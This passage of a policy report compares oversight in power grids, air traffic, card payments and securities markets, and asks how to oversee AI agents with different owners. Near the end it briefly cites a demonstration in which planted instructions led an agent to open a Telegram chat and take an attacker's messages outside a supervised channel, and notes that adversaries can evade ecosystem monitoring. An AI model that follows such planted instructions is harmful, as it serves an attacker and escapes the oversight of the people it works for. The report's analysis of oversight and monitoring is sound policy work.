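Much of the delay in settling the details concerns aircraft outside the exchange. The FAA reopened public comment in January on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, in the airspace around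 busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a pilot without the equipment could have to avoid a drone too small to spot in time.

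## How do payment networks police banks and merchants they do not own?

Card networks deal with fewer outsiders than the drone companies do, because a shop cannot take card payments until a bank in the network agrees to take responsibility for the shop. Visa and Mastercard own neither the shops nor the banks, and they don't issue cards or lend money. Banks built both networks and owned them until Mastercard listed its shares in 2006 and Visa in 2008. The networks govern mainly by contract, which makes them a large working example of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. They are already writing rules for purchases by AI agents.

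### Following $680 from the buyer to the shop

Suppose the agent in the printer example pays the $680 by card. The buyer's bank, called the issuer, provided the card, and the shop's bank, called the acquirer, connects the shop to the network.

1. The shop sends its acquirer the amount and the card number, or a "token" (a substitute number that is less useful to a thief).
2. The acquirer adds the shop's identity and business category and passes the message to the network.
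3. The network checks the message, estimates the risk of fraud and forwards it to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks the buyer's funds and usual spending, then approves or refuses the payment.
5. The answer travels back along the same path, usually within seconds.
6. Later, the shop submits the final amount. The network works out what the banks owe one another, the issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the shop, with fees taken along the way.

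The shop, the acquirer, the network and the issuer can each stop the payment before the printer ships. After that, the buyer's remedy is to dispute the charge.

Visa analyses more than 200 billion transactions a year and 500 data elements in each, according to its *Security and Trust*. But most of this data describes the payment rather than the purchase. An ordinary payment message doesn't include the buyer's instructions, such as a Friday deadline. It also doesn't list the goods, although payments on some business cards include itemised data.

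### How a private rulebook reaches the shop

A shop usually signs a contract with an acquirer rather than with Visa, and the acquirer's own contract obliges it to enforce the network's rules. Visa holds the acquirer responsible for overseeing its merchants and for losses they cause. If a furniture shop goes bankrupt with 500 undelivered sofas, the customers claim refunds from their card issuers, the issuers claim the money from the acquirer, and the acquirer is unlikely to recover it. Acquirers therefore examine shops before accepting them and may hold back part of a risky shop's takings.

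A payment network can fine a bank, restrict its membership or expel it. It can also make an acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, drop that merchant. When an acquirer drops a merchant for reasons such as excessive fraud, it must add the merchant to a list that Mastercard runs, normally for five years. Other acquirers check the list before taking on new customers, so one bank's decision can cut a merchant off from card payments almost everywhere.

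Network rules also determine who pays when something goes wrong. In a chargeback, the issuer refunds the cardholder and recovers the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence. Networks have used such rules to change behaviour. Before October 2015, US issuers usually bore the loss when a criminal paid in a shop with a counterfeit card. From then on, the loss generally fell on the shop's side if the real card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. A shop could avoid the loss by buying a reader. Online, the shop usually bears the loss from a stolen card, but the issuer generally bears it if it has verified the buyer's identity.

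A payment network can decide in advance who pays, because everyone has accepted the rule as a condition of taking part, whereas a court would struggle to decide which of two hundred sellers had been negligent. However, Visa omits proprietary and security details from the published version of its rules and does not treat its notices to member banks as public documents (Visa, 2026), so a shop may have to ask its acquirer what a rule requires.

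### What happens when disputes pass 1.5% of payments

Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program measures fraud and disputes every month for payments made without the card present, which include online purchases. The formula, from the fact sheet by Visa (2025), is:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

The limits below apply in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The fee figures come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, by the payment company Checkout.com.

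| Who breaches | Ratio since April 2026 | Minimum cases a month | Fee per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | 1,500 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | 1,500 | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | 1,500 | $8 |

A hypothetical American electronics shop has 120,000 settled Visa payments in a month. Issuers report 900 of them as fraud, and 700 of those also become disputes. Customers dispute another 500 payments for other reasons, such as a parcel that never arrived. The 700 disputed fraud payments count twice, once as fraud reports and once as disputes, so the total is 2,100 cases, or 1.75% of payments. This puts the shop over both the ratio and the minimum.

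If this is the shop's first breach in 12 months, it has 15 days to submit a plan to fix the problem and faces no fees for three months, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025). After those three months, the fee is 2,100 × $8, or $16,800 a month. Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the shop, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

At the same sales volume, the shop needs to get below 1,800 cases. Winning disputes won't help, because disputes count even when the shop wins them, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). Complaints that the shop settles through a pre-dispute service generally don't count. If it refunds 350 of the 500 unhappy customers this way, it passes the test with 1,750 cases and a ratio of 1.46%, even though it hasn't prevented any fraud.

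The acquirer may act before Visa does, because its own limit is a third of the merchant's. An acquirer with 10 million payments and 49,000 cases a month is 1,000 cases away from a breach. Dropping this shop would give it room for about 2,500 more cases. If the acquirer breaches its limit, its other merchants with ratios of 0.5% or more can face fees too.

The programme covers a very large number of independent businesses, but it depends on cardholders or their banks reporting a problem. Customers who agreed to an inflated price and received their printers would rarely file a dispute, so the ratios of two hundred overcharging sellers could all stay near zero.

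### How networks recognise a purchase by an agent

Online fraud checks often look for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm and a familiar device. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes how payments fail because an agent running in a data centre has neither and may be unable to receive a one-time code by text message. The networks have responded by creating ways for agents to identify themselves.

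Mastercard registers and verifies an agent before it can use Agent Pay, according to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. The agent pays with an "agentic token" tied to that agent and the user's permissions and limits. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* adds that a user can cancel one agent's tokens while the others keep working, and that the network can identify an agent whose purchases repeatedly lead to disputes. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which proves consent by linking the user's identity, instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. According to Eco, the ordinary rules for token payments apply to losses, so the issuer bears fraud losses if the token was valid and the payment stayed within its limits, and cardholders keep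 their right to a chargeback.

Visa requires companies that provide AI agents to register (Goodwin, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, 2026). Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare (Visa, 2025), an agent sends the merchant cryptographic signatures that show Visa has approved it and identify the customer it represents. Each signature expires and works at only one merchant, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. By July 2026, agents were using Visa's system to buy from independent merchants in Europe.

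Visa's October 2026 rulebook also covers consent, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The provider must verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before the agent acts, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria the cardholder has defined, and the order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider. The rules make the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions but leave the existing dispute procedure unchanged.

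Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, isn't tied to one card network. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the user's limits, such as $700 for a printer.
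2. The user approves both on a screen that no language model controls. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which identifies the agent allowed to use them.
3. The agent finds a printer, and the shop sends a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for that exact order.
5. The provider of the card credentials checks the payment against the user's limits, and the shop checks the order. Both use ordinary software with fixed rules for these checks.
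6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

These records show more than those of an ordinary card payment, including what the user approved and what the shop sold. But the shop and the agent hold the purchase mandate, while the network, if it takes part, holds the payment mandate, so someone has to bring the two together in a dispute. AP2 does not specify how. The rules of the card or other payment method determine who bears the loss.

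### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Signatures are most useful when an agent has exceeded a limit. In a harder case from Goodwin, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and make the connection. The agent had permission to pay and the airline supplied a valid ticket, but the traveller can't realistically use it.

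Visa's rule seems to make the cardholder responsible for an agent's purchases, but under US law the result may depend on the type of card. For debit cards, Goodwin considers a payment authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Chargeflow is less certain, because the debit card rule was written for people and regulators have not said whether it covers AI agents. Credit card customers can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this right for purchases they regret, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A large merchant can shift that risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small shop has less bargaining power.

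The shop and the cardholder may both have been unable to prevent the mistake. The agent's provider controls how the agent interprets an instruction, so the logic behind the chip-reader rule would often put the loss on the provider. The networks haven't adopted such a rule. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses between merchants, issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud. But American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. It issues many of its own cards, so it can make that promise without first persuading thousands of banks.

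The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would cover one cause of bad purchases. If a provider is paid for proposing a contract, its agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. That would help when a shopping agent favours a shop for a commission, but a separate comparison tool could still skew the ranking without the provider's knowledge.

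### Central banks above the networks

Central banks oversee payment systems because a failure can stop people from buying food or leave banks unable to settle with one another. International principles from 2012 cover matters such as governance, settlement risk and recovery from outages. Central banks apply these principles, or rules based on them, under national or European law.

In the UK, the Bank of England supervises the European arms of Visa and Mastercard. It can demand information from them, give them binding directions and fine them. In June 2018, a faulty switch in a Visa data centre caused about 5.2 million payments to fail across Europe. The Bank then used its legal powers to make Visa carry out the recommendations of an independent review.

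The European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area also oversee card schemes. American oversight is narrower. The US government has designated eight clearing and settlement organisations as systemically important, but none is a card network. The Federal Reserve limits the fees that large banks receive on debit payments and requires every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Some central banks regulate prices more broadly. Australia's central bank banned surcharges on card payments from October 2026, although a critic cited in Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update April 10* (2026) argued that Visa and Mastercard would benefit most.

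This supervision can keep a network running and limit some of its charges, but it doesn't cover whether an agent chose a suitable printer. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in September 2026 that identity checks, liability and fraud remained open problems for shopping agents. The UK Treasury consulted on whether its payment rules need to change, but had not published a response by mid-November.

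### Complaints about private rule-makers

A payment network may also use its rules to protect its business. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued Visa, which handled more than 60% of US debit payments, accusing it of using its contracts to keep rivals out of the debit market. Visa called the case meritless and said it faced many competitors in a growing market. The issue could matter more with agents, because an agent that can't register with the main networks may be unable to pay at most shops. The networks say registration protects against fraud, and they have published some of the technical standards for others to use.

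Lawful merchants can also lose access. In July 2025, Valve removed some adult games from its online store, Steam, after pressure from payment companies. Mastercard said that it allowed all lawful purchases and had not required restrictions on any game. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to acquirers and processors, which then cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that damage the brand. Both accounts could be true, because when a network enforces vague rules through banks that fear penalties, the banks may ban more than the network asked them to. The merchant then has nobody to appeal to directly.

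Other payments avoid the networks. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent can pay a website in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It suits purchases such as a one-cent database query, for which a card fee could be many times the price. But the payment settles at once, and the buyer has no right to a chargeback, as FBT Gibbons points out.

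Regulators have begun looking for financial activity by AI agents through the tools that agents use. In *How are AI agents used*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools and used download counts to estimate their popularity. The share of use going to tools that take actions, instead of only reading or analysing information, rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Financial transactions were a fast-growing category, and a trial with the UK's financial authorities included tracking them. Download counts can show regulators that payment tools are spreading, but not whether an agent has paid anyone.

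The networks have responded by offering their controls for other kinds of payment. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced a service that lets registered agents pay by card or stablecoin within enforced limits. Visa (2026) has published a rulebook for payments between UK bank accounts. Both apply only if the payer and the recipient choose to join. An agent with its own stablecoin wallet can pay a stranger without an acquirer, so no bank has accepted responsibility for the stranger.

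## How did securities regulators get a view across competing exchanges?

A card network sees every payment that passes through it, but no US stock trading venue sees all the trading in even one company, because the same shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges and many private venues. Much of that trading is between programs that belong to rival firms. The programs react to one another in thousandths of a second and communicate only through orders and prices. This makes the stock market a closer parallel to AI agents with different owners than power plants, airliners or card payments are.

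Two federal agencies supervise this trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and stock options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. On 6 May 2010 a sudden fall in prices, now known as the flash crash, spread from the CFTC's markets to the SEC's within minutes.

### Half an hour in May 2010

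Prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. These figures come from the agencies' joint report, whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using several programs and some manual trading.

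High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts the fund's program sold. At 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves. Because the program's formula set its sales at nine per cent of volume, those trades alone raised its sales target by about 2,400 contracts, although they had added only about 200 to the traders' holdings.

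Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pushed stock prices down too. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to trade had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but so many stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers. Brokers that usually filled small investors' orders in-house sent them to the exchanges instead. The fall also triggered stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Some sellers found only "stub quotes", placeholder bids that firms posted because they had to quote a price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had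 been trading at about $40, sold for one cent.

Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

On May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares as a safeguard, but orders could still go to exchanges that hadn't slowed. The safeguard may have made the market disruption worse. Some people thought it reduced the number of buyers in the market, while others thought it attracted them, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

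### Five months to work out what happened

CME had records of the futures trades but not of the arbitrageurs' matching sales of shares. Each stock exchange had records of the orders that reached it, but those records didn't show why the usual buyers had left. The agencies' staff had to combine records in different formats and interview trading firms about their decisions. They published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the joint report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

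The cause remains disputed. News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That figure is a weak defence, because the program was aiming for 9% of the volume during the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study led by the economist Andrei Kirilenko, used CME's order records and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. But traders can make an unusual market worse even when they trade as usual. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit.

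In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though how much his orders mattered is still uncertain. CME had held the records of those orders all along, so missing data did not cause the delay in his case.

### Following one order across firms

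Before the crash, the SEC got trading data from brokers mainly through a request system called "blue sheets". It covered completed trades, so it left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order in US-listed shares and options and in shares that trade outside the exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works.

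Exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or carry out an order. The record of a new order includes a code for the customer, the broker's name, and the date and time. It also includes the security, whether the customer is buying or selling, the quantity, any price limit and any special instructions.

In an invented example, a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which splits it between two exchanges.

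| Who reports | Event | Identifier received | Identifier passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Accepts the order and sends it to B | None | A1 |
| Broker B | Accepts it and splits it into 600 and 400 shares | A1 | B1 and B2 |
| Exchange 1 | Sells the customer 600 shares | B1 | None |
| Exchange 2 | Cancels the order for 400 at the customer's request | B2 | None |

Neither exchange knows about A1. The database matches each identifier passed on with the same identifier received, joins the four reports into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain", and gives the chain one number. If B records A1 wrongly, the chain breaks until someone corrects the error. A separate customer code lets investigators find the same person's orders at other brokers.

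The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the database, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it. Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may query it, and only for regulatory work. Brokers supply most of the data but can't search one another's orders.

Firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so regulators can use the database to investigate a crash but not to stop one. It also excludes futures, so if the 2010 crash happened again, the SEC could follow the shares from order to sale but would still need CME's records to see the fund's program and the high-frequency traders who bought from it.

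### Fourteen years, and a dispute over the bill

The SEC adopted the rule requiring the database in 2012 and approved the industry's plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from higher volume. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original estimates. The exchanges that controlled spending could pass costs to brokers, who had no vote. FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes.

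In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the SEC's funding order because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their whole share to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The court did not rule on whether the SEC may run such a database. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new formula under which the exchanges and FINRA together, the buyers' brokers, and the sellers' brokers pay a third each. It restricts new fees that would pass the exchanges' share to brokers, and the power to bill brokers expires in March 2028. The American Securities Association, which had won the 2025 case, also challenged the new formula.

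In a lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024, investors argue that collecting records of everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing is an unreasonable search under the US Constitution, and that Congress never authorised it. The court put the case on hold until July 2026 while the SEC reviewed the system. The industry's main security worry is that a single database of every investor's trades would attract hackers.

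The SEC has met some of these objections by removing data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. A January 2026 order made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the details they already held. Investigators can still follow a customer code, but they must ask the broker who the customer is. In March 2026 the SEC approved deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still 2.8 times the original estimate.

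On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the 2012 rule and take over the database. Exchanges and brokers would send it much the same data directly, and Congress would pay (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to a tenth of a second. Fast programs can react to one another many times in that period, so investigators might not be able to tell which firm acted first.

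Comments are open until 25 January 2027. Many of the database's critics support the change. SIFMA, a brokers' trade group, had called for SEC control in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, blaming the current governance for insular decisions and overspending. FINRA (2026) says that supervision still needs a consolidated record. Public funding would end the argument over which firms pay, but the database would then depend on Congress's yearly budget.

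### Halts, price bands and checks at the broker

The SEC and the exchanges also changed how trading stops. Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the 1987 crash, but none tripped in 2010 because the first threshold was a fall of 10%. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The first two each stop trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if reached before 3:25 p.m., and the third stops it for the rest of the day.

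In June 2010, the exchanges began pausing trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The bad trades that triggered a pause still went through. In 2013, the exchanges replaced the pauses with price bands that prevent such trades during normal hours. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% above and below the average price over the past five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies' shares and very cheap shares.

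If Accenture averaged $40, the band would run from $38 to $42. An order to sell at any price could not match a one-cent bid. It would wait at $38, and if nobody bought within 15 seconds, trading in Accenture would pause everywhere for five minutes. An auction would then set a new price. A company with bad news can still lose most of its value, but in steps that give buyers time to respond.

The third change applies before an order reaches any exchange. Some brokers had let customers send unchecked orders straight to the market under the broker's name. A November 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a customer's credit limit and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

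On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Such checks suit errors that a firm can recognise from its own orders. They would probably not have stopped the mutual fund's sale in 2010, because the fund could afford the sale and intended to make it. The rule also doesn't cover futures.

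### Do halts calm a market or hurry it?

A halt gives people time to check their data and find buyers, but the prospect of one can also frighten them into selling early. If the index is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, an investor who needs cash today has a reason to sell now, and those sales push the index towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

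China's experience in January 2016 is the most striking evidence for it. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market fell 5%, paused, and reached 7% within a couple of minutes of reopening, so it closed less than half an hour after the day's trading began. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, when it had been in force for four trading days. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had little time to sell.

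The American thresholds are further apart. In March 2020, as covid spread, a 7% fall in the index halted trading on four days, but the index did not fall 13% on any of them. A working group of the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt.

Pauses in single shares have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares). Firms could not easily value a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading, so they were reluctant to buy it, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

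Trading halts have a better record when they apply everywhere at once and have well-spaced limits. CME's five-second pause appears to have helped in 2010, whereas the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown left traders free to trade elsewhere. All these limits respond to sudden price moves, so software that slowly learned to keep prices high would never trigger them.

### A council for risks that no regulator owns

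The SEC can combine stock exchanges' records, but a crisis may also involve banks, insurers and futures markets. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in July 2010, mainly in response to the 2008 financial crisis, to find risks that span these sectors. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

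The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, supplies the council with data and analysis. Before requiring financial companies to report data, it must check whether another regulator already has it. Its director can also issue a subpoena after explaining in writing why the data is necessary. In 2024 the office issued a rule to collect daily data on a market worth about $2 trillion, where firms make short-term loans to one another, secured by bonds, without using a clearing house. Regulators had previously lacked a regular record of the individual loans, even though a run on similar lending had helped spread the 2008 crisis.

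Critics who want a stronger council point out that it mostly can't act on what it finds. It can recommend a rule to another agency, but that agency may refuse if it explains why. The council's strongest power is to place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies. The insurer MetLife won its release in court in 2016, partly because the council had not weighed the costs, and the council had released the other three by 2018. The council's chair also changes with the president. In 2018 the Treasury cut the research office's staff by about a third.

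The council can still apply pressure. In August 2012 the SEC's chair abandoned a plan to limit the danger of a panic in money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, because three of the five commissioners opposed it. The council published its own proposals that November and threatened to recommend them formally. The SEC adopted new rules in July 2014, nearly six years after a run on those funds.

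## Which features of these roles carry over to AI agents, and what should an overseer be told to watch?

Each of these four integrators relies on something specific to its industry, and an overseer of AI agents would lack some of these things.

| | Electricity grid | Air traffic | Card networks | US securities markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quantity | Frequency, voltage and the load on each line | Position, height and time to closest approach | Payments, and the ratio of fraud reports and disputes to them | Orders and prices |
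| Who must register | Owners and operators of plants and lines above a minimum size | Aircraft, pilots and airline flights | Banks, and merchants through their banks | Exchanges and brokers, with a code for each customer |
| Where activity passes | The wires | Controlled airspace | The network's own payment messages | Many venues, whose records a database joins afterwards |
| Legal authority | Standards under federal law, and binding instructions | National law and international standards | Contract, with some oversight by central banks | Federal law |
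| Who pays | Electricity customers, through charges on utilities | Airlines and passengers, through charges and taxes | Mostly merchants, through card fees | For the order database: exchanges, FINRA and brokers |
| What prompted the rules | Blackouts in 1965 and 2003 | Collisions in 1956, 1986 and 2002 | Steady losses from fraud | Crashes in 1987 and 2010 |

Only the card networks acted without needing a disaster first, because fraud cost their members money every month. Harm from interactions between agents often falls on outsiders, as inflated prices do, so oversight of agents is more likely to follow the other three histories, where action came only after a disaster.

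### What agents lack

A grid operator can tell from one number, the frequency, whether supply matches demand across a whole region. No single number shows the combined effect of agents' actions, such as a printer order, a false police tip and an edit to a shared file. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agents to ships, whose transponders broadcast their location, speed and ownership, and proposes unique identifiers and central incident reporting for AI systems. Unlike a ship, an agent has no single location to broadcast, because it can act on forty websites at once. With an identifier, an overseer could see who acted, but not whether the actions together did harm.

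Registration is also harder for agents than for power stations. A power station takes years to build, but a deployer can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening, so a count of agents means little. A register would also cover honest deployers best. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could register under many names and have them vouch for one another. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but agents that people run on their own machines have no such issuer.

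Much agent activity also doesn't pass through any common point. Most of the agent orders that Forter counted were placed through ordinary web pages, and an agent can leave a supervised channel halfway through a task. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which planted instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram.

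But agents depend on a few things that a small number of companies supply. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and that three providers took 88% of companies' spending on models. Reed and colleagues treat dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a risk, because one failure could stop many services. The same dependence also means that an overseer can look for problems at a small number of providers.

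Each of these places offers only a partial view. A payment network sees purchases but would not have seen the Philadelphia tip. A cloud company knows which customers use its computers, but usually not why. A model provider can see the instructions and answers that pass through its service, but not those of an open model running on someone else's machine. A large marketplace sees every offer on its own site.

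The gaps matter more when someone is hiding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring the AI ecosystem. This is a serious problem for an overseer trying to catch criminals. It matters less when shoppers' agents all switch supplier on the same day, because the shoppers have nothing to conceal and an overseer who saw half of the agents would usually notice the pattern. Sellers who overcharge fall in between, because they have no reason to hide until an overseer's findings start to cost them money.

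### A mandate that fits

An overseer has no single gauge, full register or gate that all activity passes through, so unlike a reliability coordinator, it cannot promise to keep the whole system working. It could have the narrower duty of looking for harm that arises from the combined conduct of agents with different deployers and that no deployer could find in its own records. A single misbehaving agent would be left to its deployer.

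The mandate should cover harm to customers and bystanders as well as breakdowns. Like grid coordinators and the Bank of England's stability committee, an overseer told only to protect "stability" would not watch for overcharging.

Reid and colleagues argue for building such monitoring while open environments are still taking shape, because it may be expensive or impossible to add later. One reason to wait is that nobody yet knows which harms will be large. A duty to measure and report is a fair compromise, since a wrong guess would waste some money but not stop legitimate business.

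### One sector, one platform or every large agent

It is easiest to start with a single sector, because it already has quantities to measure and laws that define harm. For payments, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, correlations between agents, and early signs of stress. Researchers would then have to work out the level at which contained activity becomes a risk to the whole system. But a financial overseer would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, and might also miss a general assistant that moves people's savings as one of its many tasks.

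An overseer attached to one platform could see agents' messages as well as their results, and could require agents to identify themselves before joining. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), designs its whole scheme around a similar setting, a "sandbox" economy in which every agent has an identifier tied to a legal owner and every link to the outside world passes through a monitored gateway. The paper concedes that the economy is valuable only because of those links, so each useful link is also a way for harm to get out.

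A platform overseer would also miss patterns that span several platforms. If the same pricing agents set prices on five marketplaces, each marketplace would find that its prices matched those on the other four and see nothing odd.

The widest scope would be every agent above some threshold, such as $10 million of transactions a month. It would still cover a general-purpose agent that moved from one sector to another. But it would miss two hundred sellers with $1 million of sales each, or $200 million in total. A deployer near the limit could also split its agents between two companies to stay under it. The threshold would work better if it applied to the provider of a model or consumer agent and counted all the copies together. It would then cover Muse, but not a pattern spread over many small providers.

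For now the evidence favours starting with a sector and requiring large providers to report on their agents' activity in it. Most of the measured harm between agents with competing interests has been in pricing and trading, where sector-based oversight works best. Someone would still have to compare security incidents across sectors.

### Correlated actions

Two agents' actions are correlated if knowing what one did helps to predict what the other will do. This can be harmless. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, any competent agent will buy it, and the buying corrects the price.

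Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore subtract each agent's response to such a gap and measure the correlation between what is left. If σ² is the variance of one agent's leftover behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between pairs, the variance of the average over N agents is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the part divided by N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same, so the variance can't fall below it. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, ρσ² was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021).

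Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on how alike two models were, though with only 21 pairs the test could have missed a small effect.

Correlation was not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language models kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. The result reversed when every agent read commentary wrongly claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error then reached five to seven times the baseline when only language models were trading. An overseer that found a high correlation would therefore need to check what information the agents had in common.

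The same measure works outside finance. Reed and colleagues give the example of content-monitoring systems that converge on the wrong standard for which speech to allow. They also write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, a claim that bank runs seem to contradict.

### Concentration on one model

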